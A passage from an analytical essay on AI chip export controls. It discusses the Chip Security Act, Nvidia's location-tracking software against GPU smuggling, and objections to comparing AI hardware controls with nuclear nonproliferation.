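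The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would permit checks other than timing signals, including periodic inspections. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a smuggler could prepare for a predictable visit, and that nuclear inspections avoid this by being random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is a good one, because the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly had time to fill a warehouse with dummies.

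The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Congress was considering the bill for its annual defence package, and on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip bills to the package (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

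By then Nvidia had started using the method. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said newer cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses signal delays to estimate where chips are and covers more than 100,000 of them, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). That is a small share of the chips Nvidia has sold. Nvidia can also impose the rule only on customers it knows about, and it earns money from the sales it is policing. A legal requirement on every exported chip would be better.

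Even a perfect system would cover only chips from participating suppliers, so Huawei could offer untracked ones. Many buyers might also object if Washington could switch off their chips from abroad. Ansari points out that the IAEA works with the consent of the states it inspects and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Tracking without a remote off switch would be easier for other governments to accept and would still catch many smugglers.

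### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Some critics think the comparison between AI and nuclear technology is fundamentally wrong. Ansari reports Milton Mueller's argument that AI is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would mean controlling computing in general. Khlaaf and her colleagues make a similar case about AI hardware. Enriched uranium has few uses, whereas an AI chip can design a drug, recommend a film or help plan a cyberattack. This range of uses is a good reason not to treat every chip shipment as suspicious, but governments may still be able to control the most powerful chips, because ordinary users rarely need thousands of them.

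The objection would be stronger if developers could train leading models on scattered computers. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are much smaller than the leading ones, and Ansari says it is unclear whether the method can keep up with them. If it can, inspectors can no longer rely on finding one huge data centre.

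Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) challenges the idea that chips are AI's equivalent of fissile material, though it does not discuss nuclear controls. It argues that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and that Chinese laboratories have adapted to having fewer chips. It proposes adding limits on how people use models and checks on who rents computing power. These additions make sense because an AI developer can partly make up for missing chips, while a bomb-maker has no substitute for fissile material. But DeepSeek's success does not prove that chip controls had no effect, since nobody knows what it would have built with more chips.

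The lack of a treaty may be the most important difference. Libya broke its promise under the NPT when it secretly bought centrifuges, and other governments could hold it to that promise. China has never promised to do without advanced AI, so a Chinese company that buys smuggled chips is evading an American rule that its own government rejects.
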